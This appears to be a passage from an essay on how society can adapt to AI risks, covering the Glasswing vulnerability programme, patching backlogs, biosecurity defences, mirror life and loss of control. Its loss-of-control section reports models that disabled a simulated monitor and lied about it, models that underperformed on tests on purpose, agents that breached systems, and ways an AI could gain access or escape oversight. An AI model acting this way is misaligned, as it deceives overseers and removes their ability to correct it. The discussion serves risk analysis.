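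Simons and colleagues also acknowledge the objection that talk of resilience can make a technology seem inevitable and pass responsibility to the people who have to live with it. The objection has some basis. The OpenAI Foundation's description of its resilience work, as quoted by Fortune, refers to challenges that "inevitably arise from more capable AI", although OpenAI is one of the companies deciding how capable AI becomes. Simons and colleagues try to counter this by assessing what the companies themselves do to make failures less likely and easier to recover from.

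## Did giving defenders early access to a powerful AI model work?

The adaptation buffer had its first large test in computer security in 2026. In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public but gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. This gave them a head start of about five or six months.

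Twelve organisations took part from the start, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, whose code anyone can read, reuse and change. IBM joined in May and about 150 others in June. Anthropic offered up to $100 million worth of free use and promised to donate $4 million for open-source security.

Companies with access found and repaired many more flaws in their own products. In open-source software, thousands of possible flaws still needed to be checked or repaired.

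### What companies did with the model

When someone reports a software flaw through the industry's common system, the flaw's record includes a number, a publication date and often the name of whoever found it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses these records to study what early access achieved. It covers 177,104 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026.

To separate the effect of access from improvements in other AI tools, Mosk compared 13 firms that had access (the twelve launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from all its models. He measured how much each group's disclosures grew between the six months before the April launch and the six months after it, and attributed the difference to access. This assumes that disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both groups, which is plausible because the groups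 showed no clear difference in trend before the launch, and the same method found no effect for a pretend launch date one year earlier. Russian firms also lacked access, but adding nine of them to the comparison group barely changed the result, because they had published only ten flaws.

The estimated effect is 0.784 on a logarithmic scale. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, firms with access disclosed more than twice as many flaws as they would have if their disclosures had grown at the same rate as those of the Chinese firms. Firms with access had averaged 29 disclosures a month each, so this means about 36 more per firm each month. Disclosures of flaws that could do the most damage rose even more, to about two and a half times the expected number, so the model was not just finding trivial mistakes.

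The size of the effect depends on which firms the 13 are compared with. Mosk also compared them with 26 large firms outside China, which could use the best public American models but not Mythos Preview. In that comparison, the increase was only about 40%. The comparison had to end in May because some of the 26 may have joined the programme in June. The effect relative to Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Part of the larger figure may still reflect American firms' general advantage in AI, although the effect remained when Mosk accounted for their access to an earlier Anthropic model.

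The firms' own security teams provide the clearest evidence that the model helped. Before it had access, the average firm published about four flaws a month that its own staff had found, compared with 32 afterwards. That increase accounts for only about a third of the total rise. Reports from outsiders, who did not have the model, roughly tripled, and most of that growth came from people with no credited finds in 2024. Some of them may have been using public AI tools, in which case part of the increase would have happened without Glasswing.

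Finding twice as many flaws could have overwhelmed the people who fix them. Mosk checked this using flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outsiders' discoveries to software makers and records the dates. Firms with access took no longer to fix these flaws than before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which package shared software for users, were also quick, passing on fixes for the firms' flaws in a median of one day.

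However, these measures include only flaws that somebody fixed and published, so they miss any backlog. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month from his 13 firms. Part of the gap arises because there were more partners than firms in the study, and because a company that repairs a service it runs itself may never publish the flaw. But the gap is large enough that even well-staffed companies may have had a backlog.

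The study also cannot show what a smaller company would do with such a model, because Anthropic chose some of the world's largest software makers. Mosk counted disclosures, not the flaws that remain in the software, and he had no data on whether customers installed the fixes.

### Where outside researchers went

Many large software makers pay outside researchers to report flaws. When a company searches its own code with a better tool, those researchers have less to find there. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers who had found at least one flaw published in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the 13 firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in code from other makers outside China, and they were no more likely to stop working.

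A small amount of the benefit therefore reached software whose makers did not have the model. For the 981 researchers who had worked mainly on the 13 firms' code, the drop was about one flaw every two years each, or roughly 40 flaws a month for the whole group. This is less than a tenth of the firms' own extra disclosures. Part of the drop may also continue a decline that began before the launch.

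The restriction on Chinese firms leaves their products less secure, which also puts people outside China at risk. The flaws in Chinese products that attackers exploit are mostly in routers and cameras, which criminals infect and combine into large networks that can attack anyone.

### Did attackers find less to use?

The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, from 1.4%. More disclosures could have led to more attacks, because attackers as well as defenders learn where to look when a flaw is published.

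The fall of about two-thirds is in the share of published flaws that attackers exploited, not the number. If companies publish 400 flaws in a month and attackers exploit six, the share is 1.5%. If companies publish 900 the next month and attackers again exploit six, the share falls to 0.7%. Something similar seems to have happened here. Both before and after the launch, the 13 firms published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, and Mosk found no significant change in this number relative to the 26 firms outside China. He calls the fall in the share suggestive rather than established.

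The result is still mildly reassuring. The extra flaws scored as high as earlier ones on a standard measure of how likely a flaw is to be exploited, yet there is no sign that attackers used them. The counts are too small to detect a moderate rise or fall in attacks, but they rule out a doubling.

This evidence can't show whether Glasswing stopped attacks that would otherwise have happened. Before the launch, attackers had probably already prepared attacks for many of the flaws they used in the spring and summer, so any benefit may take longer to appear. There were only about four cases a month in which attackers were already using a flaw when one of the 13 firms published it, so even a large fall would be hard to detect within six months.

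### The repair backlog

Most companies also depend on open-source code. A few volunteers may maintain a program that runs on millions of machines. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May, the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws and estimated that 6,202 of them were serious.

| Serious open-source flaws, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
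| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

Human reviewers judged about nine in ten of the flaws they checked to be real, though not always serious. The 530 reports include some that maintainers had asked to receive unchecked. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 flaws, so part of the backlog consisted of flaws that maintainers didn't yet know about.

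Anthropic gave three reasons why maintainers had fixed only 75 flaws. First, many reports were recent. By convention, whoever finds a flaw gives the maintainer about 90 days before publishing it, and most of that time remained. Second, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic had probably missed some fixes. Third, maintainers were overloaded, partly because other people were sending them many poor AI-written reports. Several said they were short of time, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

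The backlog had not cleared by November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger as of 2 November. The ledger listed 37,966 findings and marked 217 of them as fixed. Since 8 September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, thinks this looks like a "staggering failure".

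The ledger does show a serious problem, but the 0.6% figure understates the share of reported flaws that maintainers had repaired. Most of the findings had probably never reached a maintainer, because people have to check them first. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 findings by October. The ledger also misses repairs. Anthropic updates it in occasional batches, and VulnCheck's search of public records found 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, more than twice the number marked as fixed.

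The ledger also lists more than 1,600 findings as duplicates, which VulnCheck treats as another bad sign. Duplicates may be good for users, since somebody else may already have repaired the flaw. But they also suggest that different people with good tools often find the same flaws. If attackers find them too, a flaw left unrepaired for six months becomes more dangerous as attackers' tools improve.

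Undercounting is unlikely to explain the whole backlog. If nine in ten of the 6,000 reviewed findings were real, people had confirmed about 5,400 flaws. Even if maintainers had fixed five times as many as VulnCheck counted, they would have fixed about 2,200, or two in five of the confirmed flaws. The 90-day convention is also a weaker explanation in November than it was in May, because the 90 days for reports made by May had ended in August.

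Anthropic responded with a free service that sends reports straight to projects that sign up, without its staff checking them first. This removes the wait for Anthropic's review but leaves the checking to maintainers. Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of its 34 published reports by early November. It rejected 19 as not being security flaws and rated the other six as low severity. VulnCheck sees this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that about 94% of its findings are real. But curl received unreviewed reports, so its results are better evidence of what happens when review is skipped than of how accurate reviewed findings are.

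Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* information page describes the service as built for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The page acknowledges that many projects are overwhelmed. Those projects still have to wait for people to check the findings, and then find time to make the repairs.

### Why the two records differ

A large company employs both the people who find flaws in its software and the people who repair them. When the number of flaws doubles, it can move programmers from other work or hire more, but a volunteer who maintains a program in the evenings can't. Anthropic reported in May that customers of its security tool, who were mostly fixing their own code, had repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker model. It said open-source repairs were slower in large part because they depend on volunteers.

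Staffing seems to matter more than whether the code is open. The Firefox browser is open-source, but its maker, Mozilla, employs programmers to work on it. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier model two Firefox versions before. The shared code that went unfixed the longest was probably code that nobody was paid to maintain.

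Suppose an AI model finds 40 serious flaws in a volunteer project on the first day, and the volunteers can repair two a month. After a six-month buffer, they have repaired 12 and 28 remain. If the model had found 80 flaws, the volunteers would still have repaired only 12. Paying someone to double the rate of repair would fix 12 more. Repairing the most dangerous flaws first would also help, although someone has to work out which those are.

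AI can do some of this work, since the same models can propose repairs, but a maintainer still has to make sure a repair doesn't break the programs that depend on the code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026), Anthropic promised in August to provide $35 million in credits for open-source security work, though credits don't pay for a maintainer's time.

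### Fixes that nobody installs

A published fix can leave customers who don't install it less safe, because attackers can use it to find what was wrong with the old version. More fixes also mean more work for customers. After the launch, one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many fixes as usual.

The Record reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had warned organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates that they would have to install quickly. Many could not do so. In *Cyber chief*, a news release about the threat to critical infrastructure, the NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that finds and exploits old weaknesses.

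In November, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers used AI agents in software designed to test an organisation's defences. In its own account, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the NCSC says that some of the attacks shut down services or gave intruders a foothold, but that the weaknesses were familiar and the tools gave attackers no new abilities. In the passage quoted by Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, the agency says the change is in how quickly, persistently and cheaply attackers can work.

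The rise began in about the month when models comparable to Mythos Preview became widely available, but that doesn't prove those models caused it. The NCSC mentions cheap open models in general, as well as people who illegally resell access to closed ones. The rise also doesn't show that Glasswing failed. The programme was meant to find unknown flaws, so it was never going to help an organisation that had left a known weakness in place for years.

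KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that on 1 December the agency advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install fixes within hours. A company with automatic updates may be able to install fixes that quickly, but a hospital that has to test each update on medical equipment first would struggle. Anthropic's advice to defenders included two-step login and detailed logs because these help even when a fix arrives late, which is the reasoning behind the "assume breach" approach.

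### The PHP emergency

In October, two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, tested every step from discovering a flaw to installing the fix. Both had been in the software for more than a decade. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that researchers had found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody could exploit them, so nobody fixed them. In 2026, another team showed with AI's help that attackers could use such flaws to take over websites, and told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language.

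This history makes the open-source backlog more worrying. Maintainers with little time sensibly ignore flaws that appear harmless, but whether a flaw is harmless depends partly on what attackers can do. A better model can make a low-priority flaw urgent, and the maintainer may not know until someone demonstrates an attack.

Word of the flaws leaked on 20 October, and the PHP team published fixes the next day. Somebody had already tried to exploit them on 17 October, according to an Amazon account quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026). Many site owners took their websites offline until they could update. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that activity became large-scale shortly after the fixes came out, and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP.

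Installing the fix was easiest for people who already knew which software they were running. *php2shell* (Deniz, 2026) describes how a team secured more than 300 websites within a day, though the account also promotes the management tool the team used. The team had a list of which servers ran which version of PHP, and automatic procedures for upgrading PHP. The fix was harder to install on older versions. PHP released complete updates for four recent versions, but for three older ones it published only minimal source code patches, which somebody had to build and install. Anyone with an even older version needed a larger upgrade.

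The feared wave of mass break-ins had not arrived by late October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* confirmed that attackers could use the flaws, and Whittaker judged that defenders had largely averted the wave. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, raised the possibility that the security industry had overreacted. The flaws were dangerous, since a tester broke into an unpatched server set up as a challenge in about 19 hours. But nobody can tell how many websites attackers would have taken over if owners had kept their sites online and updated them at leisure. Mass attacks may not have happened because defenders prepared well, because attackers were slow, or because the threat was smaller than it looked.

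### Which step limits adaptation?

Finding flaws was once the slow part of securing software. In May, Anthropic said that progress now depended on how quickly people could check, report and repair the flaws AI had found, and later evidence supports this. Progress also depends on people installing the fixes, which neither Mosk's study nor Anthropic's ledger measures.

When attackers get a good model, the share of a program's dangerous flaws that its users are safe from equals the share that defenders have found, times the share of those that maintainers have repaired, times the share of users who have installed the repairs. The percentages in this table are invented.

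| Software | Found | Repaired | Installed | Users protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company, automatic updates | 80% | 90% | 95% | 68% |
| Large company, customers update by hand | 80% | 90% | 40% | 29% |
| Volunteer project, users update by hand | 80% | 20% | 40% | 6% |

If a better model found every flaw in the volunteer project, protection would rise only from 6% to 8%. Enough paid help to repair 90% of the known flaws would raise it to 29%, and adding automatic updates would raise it to 68%. For the large company whose customers update by hand, getting the updates installed matters most.

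Slow repairs limit adaptation for volunteer-run software, and slow installation limits it for organisations that update late. Glasswing helped defenders find flaws, which AI had already made the easiest step, although it also helped companies that could handle repair and installation themselves. Early access would achieve more if it came with money for maintainers and with updates that customers don't have to test and install by hand.

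A longer buffer would help maintainers who are working through a queue. It would do much less for organisations like those in the NCSC's November account, whose weaknesses were already known before the buffer began. They need staff, or suppliers who will keep their systems up to date, which a few more months of secrecy about a new model would not provide.

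## Which dangers from AI could society not adapt to?

A company whose website goes down for a day can restore it and repair the flaw. Society can adapt to a danger in this way only if people survive its first occurrence to learn from it, have time to notice the harm before it becomes irreversible, and can build a defence that works. Scientists noticed decades ago that coral reefs were bleaching, but the reefs still have no such defence.

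Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, distinguish between catastrophes, which may affect a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery, and existential risks, which do not allow recovery. Like Wildavsky, they argue that society should prevent dangers it could not recover from. But recovery alone does not mean that a society adapted successfully. Europe recovered from the Black Death, but only after about a third of its people had died.

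### Five defences against a biological attack

AI models could help somebody make and release a dangerous disease. Five kinds of defence would reduce the harm, and all but the first also protect people from natural epidemics.

The first is to screen orders for DNA. Laboratories buy custom-made DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins and check that the customer is legitimate. This counts as adaptation to AI because it works whatever the models can do. Screening has been in use for more than two decades, but the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) describes it as increasingly insufficient. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center point out that it is not mandatory across the whole private market in the United States. Some laboratories can also make DNA on their own machines,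 and Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* warns that tamper-proof screening on those machines will be difficult.

Early detection means finding an outbreak before hospitals fill up, for instance by looking for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026) says that COVID-19 exposed failures in existing monitoring and that outbreak detection is still too reactive. A monitoring network needs laboratories and staff even in years when it finds nothing, which makes it an easy target for budget cuts.

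Protective equipment is the simplest defence to prepare. A reusable respirator with replaceable filters costs around $30, so a country could equip 10 million essential workers for about $300 million, plus storage. The workers also need to know how to fit them. A government that waits until an outbreak begins will compete with every other country for respirators.

Cleaner indoor air protects people without requiring them to do anything. Portable filters already sell for a few hundred dollars per room. Lamps that emit far-ultraviolet light have inactivated most airborne microbes in test rooms, but few buildings have them, and researchers are still studying their long-term effects on indoor air. Equipping a country's schools, offices and care homes would take years.

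Vaccines take longest to arrive after an attack. Regulators authorised the first well-tested COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, wants to reduce this to 100 days. But in August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects, worth nearly $500 million, at BARDA, the agency that pays for emergency medicines and vaccines. Developers can redesign mRNA vaccines faster than any other type. The government's 2026 budget proposal would have cut BARDA by a further $361 million, according to a forum essay, *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic*.

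Apart from the vaccine times, the costs and lead times in this table are rough judgements.

| Defence | Ready in 2026? | Main cost | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Widely used, but not compulsory for every seller | Software and staff time | Months to improve the software; a year or more to pass and enforce a law |
| Early detection | Partly | Laboratories and staff, every year | One to three years to build a network |
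| Protective equipment | Yes, if bought in advance | About $30 per worker, plus storage | Months to stockpile; days to hand out |
| Cleaner indoor air | Filters are; far-ultraviolet lamps are less proven | A few hundred dollars per room, plus upkeep | Years to reach most buildings |
| Fast vaccines | Partly | Billions of dollars | 326 days for COVID-19; the goal is 100 |

These defences depend on each other. Suppose infections double every five days and doctors notice the outbreak at 1,000 infections. Even if a vaccine arrives 100 days later, infections will have doubled 20 times by then, reaching a billion if nothing slows the spread. In practice people would change their behaviour long before that, but the vaccine would still come too late for most of them. If masks and cleaner air stretch the doubling time to 25 days, infections double only four times in those 100 days and reach 16,000.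 At the original rate of growth, noticing the outbreak at 1,000 infections instead of 32,000 gives 25 more days to respond.

The protective equipment and air-cleaning systems have to be in place before the attack, because they protect people while vaccines are being made. An adaptation buffer of a few months would be long enough to fill a warehouse with respirators but far too short to refit a country's buildings.

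### Does biology favour the attacker?

In 2025, Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, compared attackers and defenders in biology. Turner (2025), in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, summarises their conclusion that attackers have a clear advantage. A disease multiplies on its own, while defenders have to discover, test, make and distribute each treatment. Making something dangerous costs far less than maintaining stockpiles and producing billions of vaccine doses. An attacker can choose among more than 1,500 known human pathogens, pick the time and place, and try again after a failure. Defenders have more money, better laboratories and open access to science, but this advantage may shrink as the technology gets cheaper.

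Hendrycks and colleagues similarly argue that cures would lag behind engineered diseases, and note that many natural viruses still have no cure.

These arguments are strong against relying on vaccines and drugs, which usually have to match the disease, but weaker against filters and respirators, which work on almost anything that spreads through the air. A defender who cleans the air does not need to guess which of the 1,500 pathogens an attacker will choose. The comparison of costs also leaves out the benefits of defence in ordinary years. If cleaner air prevents enough influenza and sick leave, some air cleaning may pay for itself even if no one attacks.

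Detection, respirators and clean air can still keep an attack that gets past DNA screening from becoming a pandemic. The layered model of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues is based on this reasoning. Turner writes that defenders cannot allow a single failure, which is true if their strategy relies only on stopping attacks.

*You don't understand the offense-defense balance* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who accepts that attack has the advantage in biology but thinks it conceivable that better technology could shift the balance towards defence. A government cannot plan on having such technology by any particular date.

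### What still stands in an attacker's way

A person with good instructions still has to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, stress that the risk depends on the user's expertise, intent and laboratory access, as well as the AI's capabilities.

The best evidence on how much AI helps comes from uplift studies, in which researchers compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. Bengio and colleagues describe early studies that found little or no effect. A later study found that a model without safeguards helped substantially with harmless tasks chosen to resemble parts of weapons work. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense reported in July 2026 that people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans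 for acquiring a weapon when they had a frontier model.

Building a weapon still takes much more than a better plan, but practical skill may be less of a barrier than it used to be. In one study, OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Nobody can ethically test the whole process from plan to weapon, and laws and treaties limit even partial tests, so the remaining uncertainty will be hard to resolve before an actual attack.

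CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* adds that the cost and expertise required for biological weapons have been falling sharply for nearly a century. Yet biological terrorism has remained rare, which suggests something besides cost has held people back. Few groups want to spread a disease that could kill their own supporters. Governments may have similar reasons for restraint. In a 2025 article summarised by the Center for Global Security Research (2026), Cross and Carus argue that advances in biotechnology do not automatically lead to new national weapons programmes.

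Steph Guerra, who led a RAND study of ways to prevent AI-assisted attacks, said in August 2026 that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026)). Her team's nine measures include prevention and preparation. The team presents public health preparedness partly as a deterrent, since an attack that would achieve little is less attractive. Deterrence should work better on a government weighing whether an attack is worthwhile than on someone who wants to cause as much harm as possible.

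The remaining barriers are a reason to build defences now, while an attack is still difficult. They also mean that some prevention is still possible. Guerra suggests giving only legitimate scientists access to the most sensitive biological data. But it is too late for prevention with some specialised AI tools. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which 23% of the best-performing biological tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those (about one in seven of the best-performing tools) were fully open source.

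### Mirror life, a danger scientists chose not to adapt to

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right glove. All known life uses the right-handed form of DNA. Mirror life, which nobody has made, would consist of organisms whose molecules are all mirror images of natural ones.

In December 2024, dozens of scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could do "unprecedented and irreversible harm", as quoted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. The scientists could not rule out deadly infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Immune systems might fail to stop the bacteria, and so might the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check. An accompanying 299-page technical report also examined whether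 anyone could reduce the danger.

If the scientists are right, mirror life would meet none of the conditions for adaptation. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that prevention has to succeed before the first organism exists, because containment might become impossible as soon as an experiment succeeds. They expect few reliable warning signs, and would plan for countermeasures and resilience only as a limited fallback.

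The main dispute is over how bad a mirror bacterium would be. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, says the evidence that it would evade immune systems is weak. In some animal studies, short mirror-image protein fragments provoked strong immune responses. He also thinks that several common antibiotics would work and that chemists could make mirror versions of others. Funders are now paying researchers to test such claims without making mirror bacteria. While the question is open, restraint is the safer choice, because researchers can reverse a decision to wait but might be unable to remove an organism that spreads on its own.

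Scientists have mostly shown that restraint. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that some of those who signed the warning had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, and that they believe nobody is now pursuing mirror bacteria. ECOticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium, and that two American funders, the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have said they will not fund such work. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises, which could prepare the way for stronger government action.

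Governments have been slower. In July 2026, people were still discussing a global moratorium, a ban under the Biological Weapons Convention and limits on the sale of long pieces of mirror DNA. The UN's scientific advisory board had warned in March that laboratories had already built several of the basic parts of a mirror cell. Biologists disagree about whether to allow scientists to build a mirror ribosome, the structure that would make a mirror cell's proteins. It could help make medicines, but it would bring a mirror cell closer. Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote a later warning, wants the limit to fall well short of a living cell, so that a small violation does not lead straight to disaster.

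Nield (2026) reported in November that scientists may now be able to detect a mirror organism (*Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*). A test may eventually help inspectors or doctors to recognise one. Detection would make it easier to check compliance with a ban, but it would not provide a treatment.

Mirror life is easier to give up than advanced AI. Oehm points out that scientists can get most of the benefits from mirror molecules, which are not very dangerous, without creating dangerous mirror bacteria. AI developers, by contrast, earn money from the same general abilities that create the danger, and several are already competing to improve them. The restraint on mirror life has also not been seriously tested, because experts think creating it would take another 10 to 30 years even if somebody tried.

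### Could anyone adapt to losing control of AI?

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. It could happen suddenly, if a system worked to escape oversight, or gradually, if people handed over more and more decisions to AI.

Toner leaves this danger out of her argument for adaptation. Societies have often adapted to powerful new tools in the wrong hands, but they have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than people. The main reason to expect adaptation to succeed is that it has worked before, and that reason does not apply here, though adaptation might still succeed.

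David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, was answering a survey about how to make people more resilient to AI when he objected that the questions assumed people would still exist (Krueger, 2026). He wrote that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". He thinks AI could surpass human intelligence across the board in about five years, and that extinction may be more likely than not. He wants an international ban on developing more powerful systems because he thinks other measures might reduce the risk, but not to an acceptable level.

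Krueger is right that nobody benefits from flood defences or retraining schemes after extinction. But some kinds of resilience could make extinction less likely. If the chance of a disaster is 10% and better-protected computer systems would block a quarter of the ways it could happen, the chance falls to 7.5%. That reduction would be very valuable, though 7.5% is still far too high to accept. His argument is therefore a good reason to prioritise prevention, but a weaker reason to neglect defences that work against both criminals and AI systems.

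Those defences could help because an AI system needs access to do damage. Bengio and colleagues list three features of its surroundings that affect the danger: how critical the systems it works with are, what resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do. A customer service chatbot with no access to cloud computers has few ways to copy itself. In tests before February 2026, models could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud companies require from new customers. Companies introduced these checks mainly to stop fraud.

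However, an AI agent that manages a company's servers already has a valid password. It might also persuade an employee to give it more access, as human attackers do with help desks. The hardest case is a system that finds flaws faster than people can repair them. In 2026, maintainers could not keep up even with the flaws that a friendly company reported to them. Hardening therefore works best against systems that are not much more capable than their defenders, and nobody knows how quickly it becomes less effective as that gap grows.

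### Would people notice in time?

Some people expect small failures to give warning before a serious one, and there is some evidence for this. In laboratory tests, researchers told models to achieve a goal at all costs, and the models disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about it. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that models behaving this way usually failed in basic ways or were caught. They also judged that AI agents could not yet operate independently for long enough to cause a real loss of control. But the length of the tasks agents could complete had been doubling about every seven months, so that judgment was already becoming outdated when they published it.

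People can learn from small failures only if they see them, and some models have deliberately scored badly on tests when told that a high score would restrict their use. Training a model not to misbehave can also teach it to hide what it does. A fall in the number of known failures could therefore mean that systems have become safer or better at avoiding detection.

The people affected by an AI incident can take months to find out about it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website, and Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*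 (2026). By comparison, the median intruder in Mandiant's 2025 investigations went undiscovered for 14 days.

Both incidents did little direct harm, so the delays mattered less than they might have, and two cases are too few to establish a typical delay. But a response that begins after two or three months would be useless against a system that could copy itself or change its own safeguards within hours. Faster detection inside AI companies and a duty to tell victims promptly would make adaptation more realistic.

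A gradual loss of control leaves more time to adapt. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that institutions could audit important AI decisions before acting on them, protect employees who report problems, and share reports so that investigators can spot a pattern across many small failures. Competition authorities, which intervene against companies that harm consumers, offer a model for removing a harmful AI system from its role.

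People might notice the change and still not reverse it. A bank that has replaced its loan officers with an AI system cannot easily go back after the officers have left and forgotten their skills, and if it goes back alone, it may lose customers to faster rivals. Bernardi and colleagues add that as AI systems produce work too complex for people to check, institutions may come to rely on AI auditors as well. Krueger counts gradual loss as a possible route to extinction for reasons like these. A society could preserve its ability to go back by occasionally running some important services without AI, as hospitals practise for power cuts, but it would have to start while people still know how to run them.

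### How much loss could adaptation remove?

This ranking starts with the danger for which adaptation could remove the largest share of the loss, assuming people have a few years to prepare.

| Danger | What adaptation could remove | How certain is the placing? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cyberattack | Most of the loss, for organisations that install repairs and can restore their systems | Fairly certain for ordinary attacks; uncertain for long failures of power or water |
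| 2. Misinformation | Perhaps a large share, since people can correct errors and repeat a vote | Very uncertain; it could be first or third |
| 3. Biological attack | A substantial share if equipment, clean air and monitoring are ready; much less if they are not | Moderately certain that it belongs below cyberattack; uncertain how far below |
| 4. Loss of control | Some of a gradual loss; perhaps almost none of a sudden one | Fairly certain for a sudden loss; very uncertain for a gradual one |

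Cyberattacks are among the easier AI dangers to adapt to, because defenders have decades of practice and most victims recover. The main exception is attacks on old equipment in power stations and waterworks, which operators may be unable to stop for repairs. A power or water failure that lasted weeks could kill people.

Misinformation rarely does all its harm at once, which gives people time to respond. But researchers struggle to measure how much it changes what people believe, and therefore whether a defence works. Some defences also have side effects. If people learn that any video might be fake, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as a forgery, a problem that Bernardi and colleagues call the "liar's dividend". Tools that prove where a recording came from avoid this better than general warnings to be suspicious.

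A biological attack could move up the list more easily than the other dangers, because its place depends largely on equipment that governments know how to buy. If most public buildings had air filters and respirators were in storage, the loss from an airborne disease might fall by as large a share as adaptation cuts the loss from a typical cyberattack. But even if adaptation cut deaths by 90% in an attack that would otherwise kill ten million people, a million would still die. By the earlier threshold rule, prevention with only a small chance of success could still be worth paying for.

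Loss of control could be gradual or sudden, and these would be better as separate entries if anyone could say which is more likely. Society might be able to adapt to a gradual loss, as with misinformation, because people could notice it and have years to act. A sudden loss to a system much more capable than the people defending against it is more like mirror life, because they might have no chance to respond after the first failure.

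## Does preparing to cope weaken prevention, and who pays?

Adaptation may not remove much of the harm from a biological attack or a loss of control over AI, so preparing for these dangers would have a serious drawback if it made people less likely to prevent them. That could happen if people cared less about a danger once they felt protected, if governments and companies diverted money and attention from prevention, or if protection encouraged people to expose more to the danger.

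### Do people stop supporting prevention?

Psychologists have two opposite predictions about how people respond to hearing about adaptation. One is risk compensation, in which people take more risks when protection is available, as a driver might after putting on a seat belt. The other is risk salience, in which hearing about protection reminds people of the danger, so they want to do more about it.

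Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015), in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, tested both. Participants read a news article that presented an irrigation technology as a way to improve efficiency, cut emissions or protect farms from drought, depending on the version. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher priority, and were more willing to subsidise the technology, than moderates who read the other versions. A second experiment did not reproduce this result. Neither experiment gave evidence that discussing adaptation reduces support for emission cuts.

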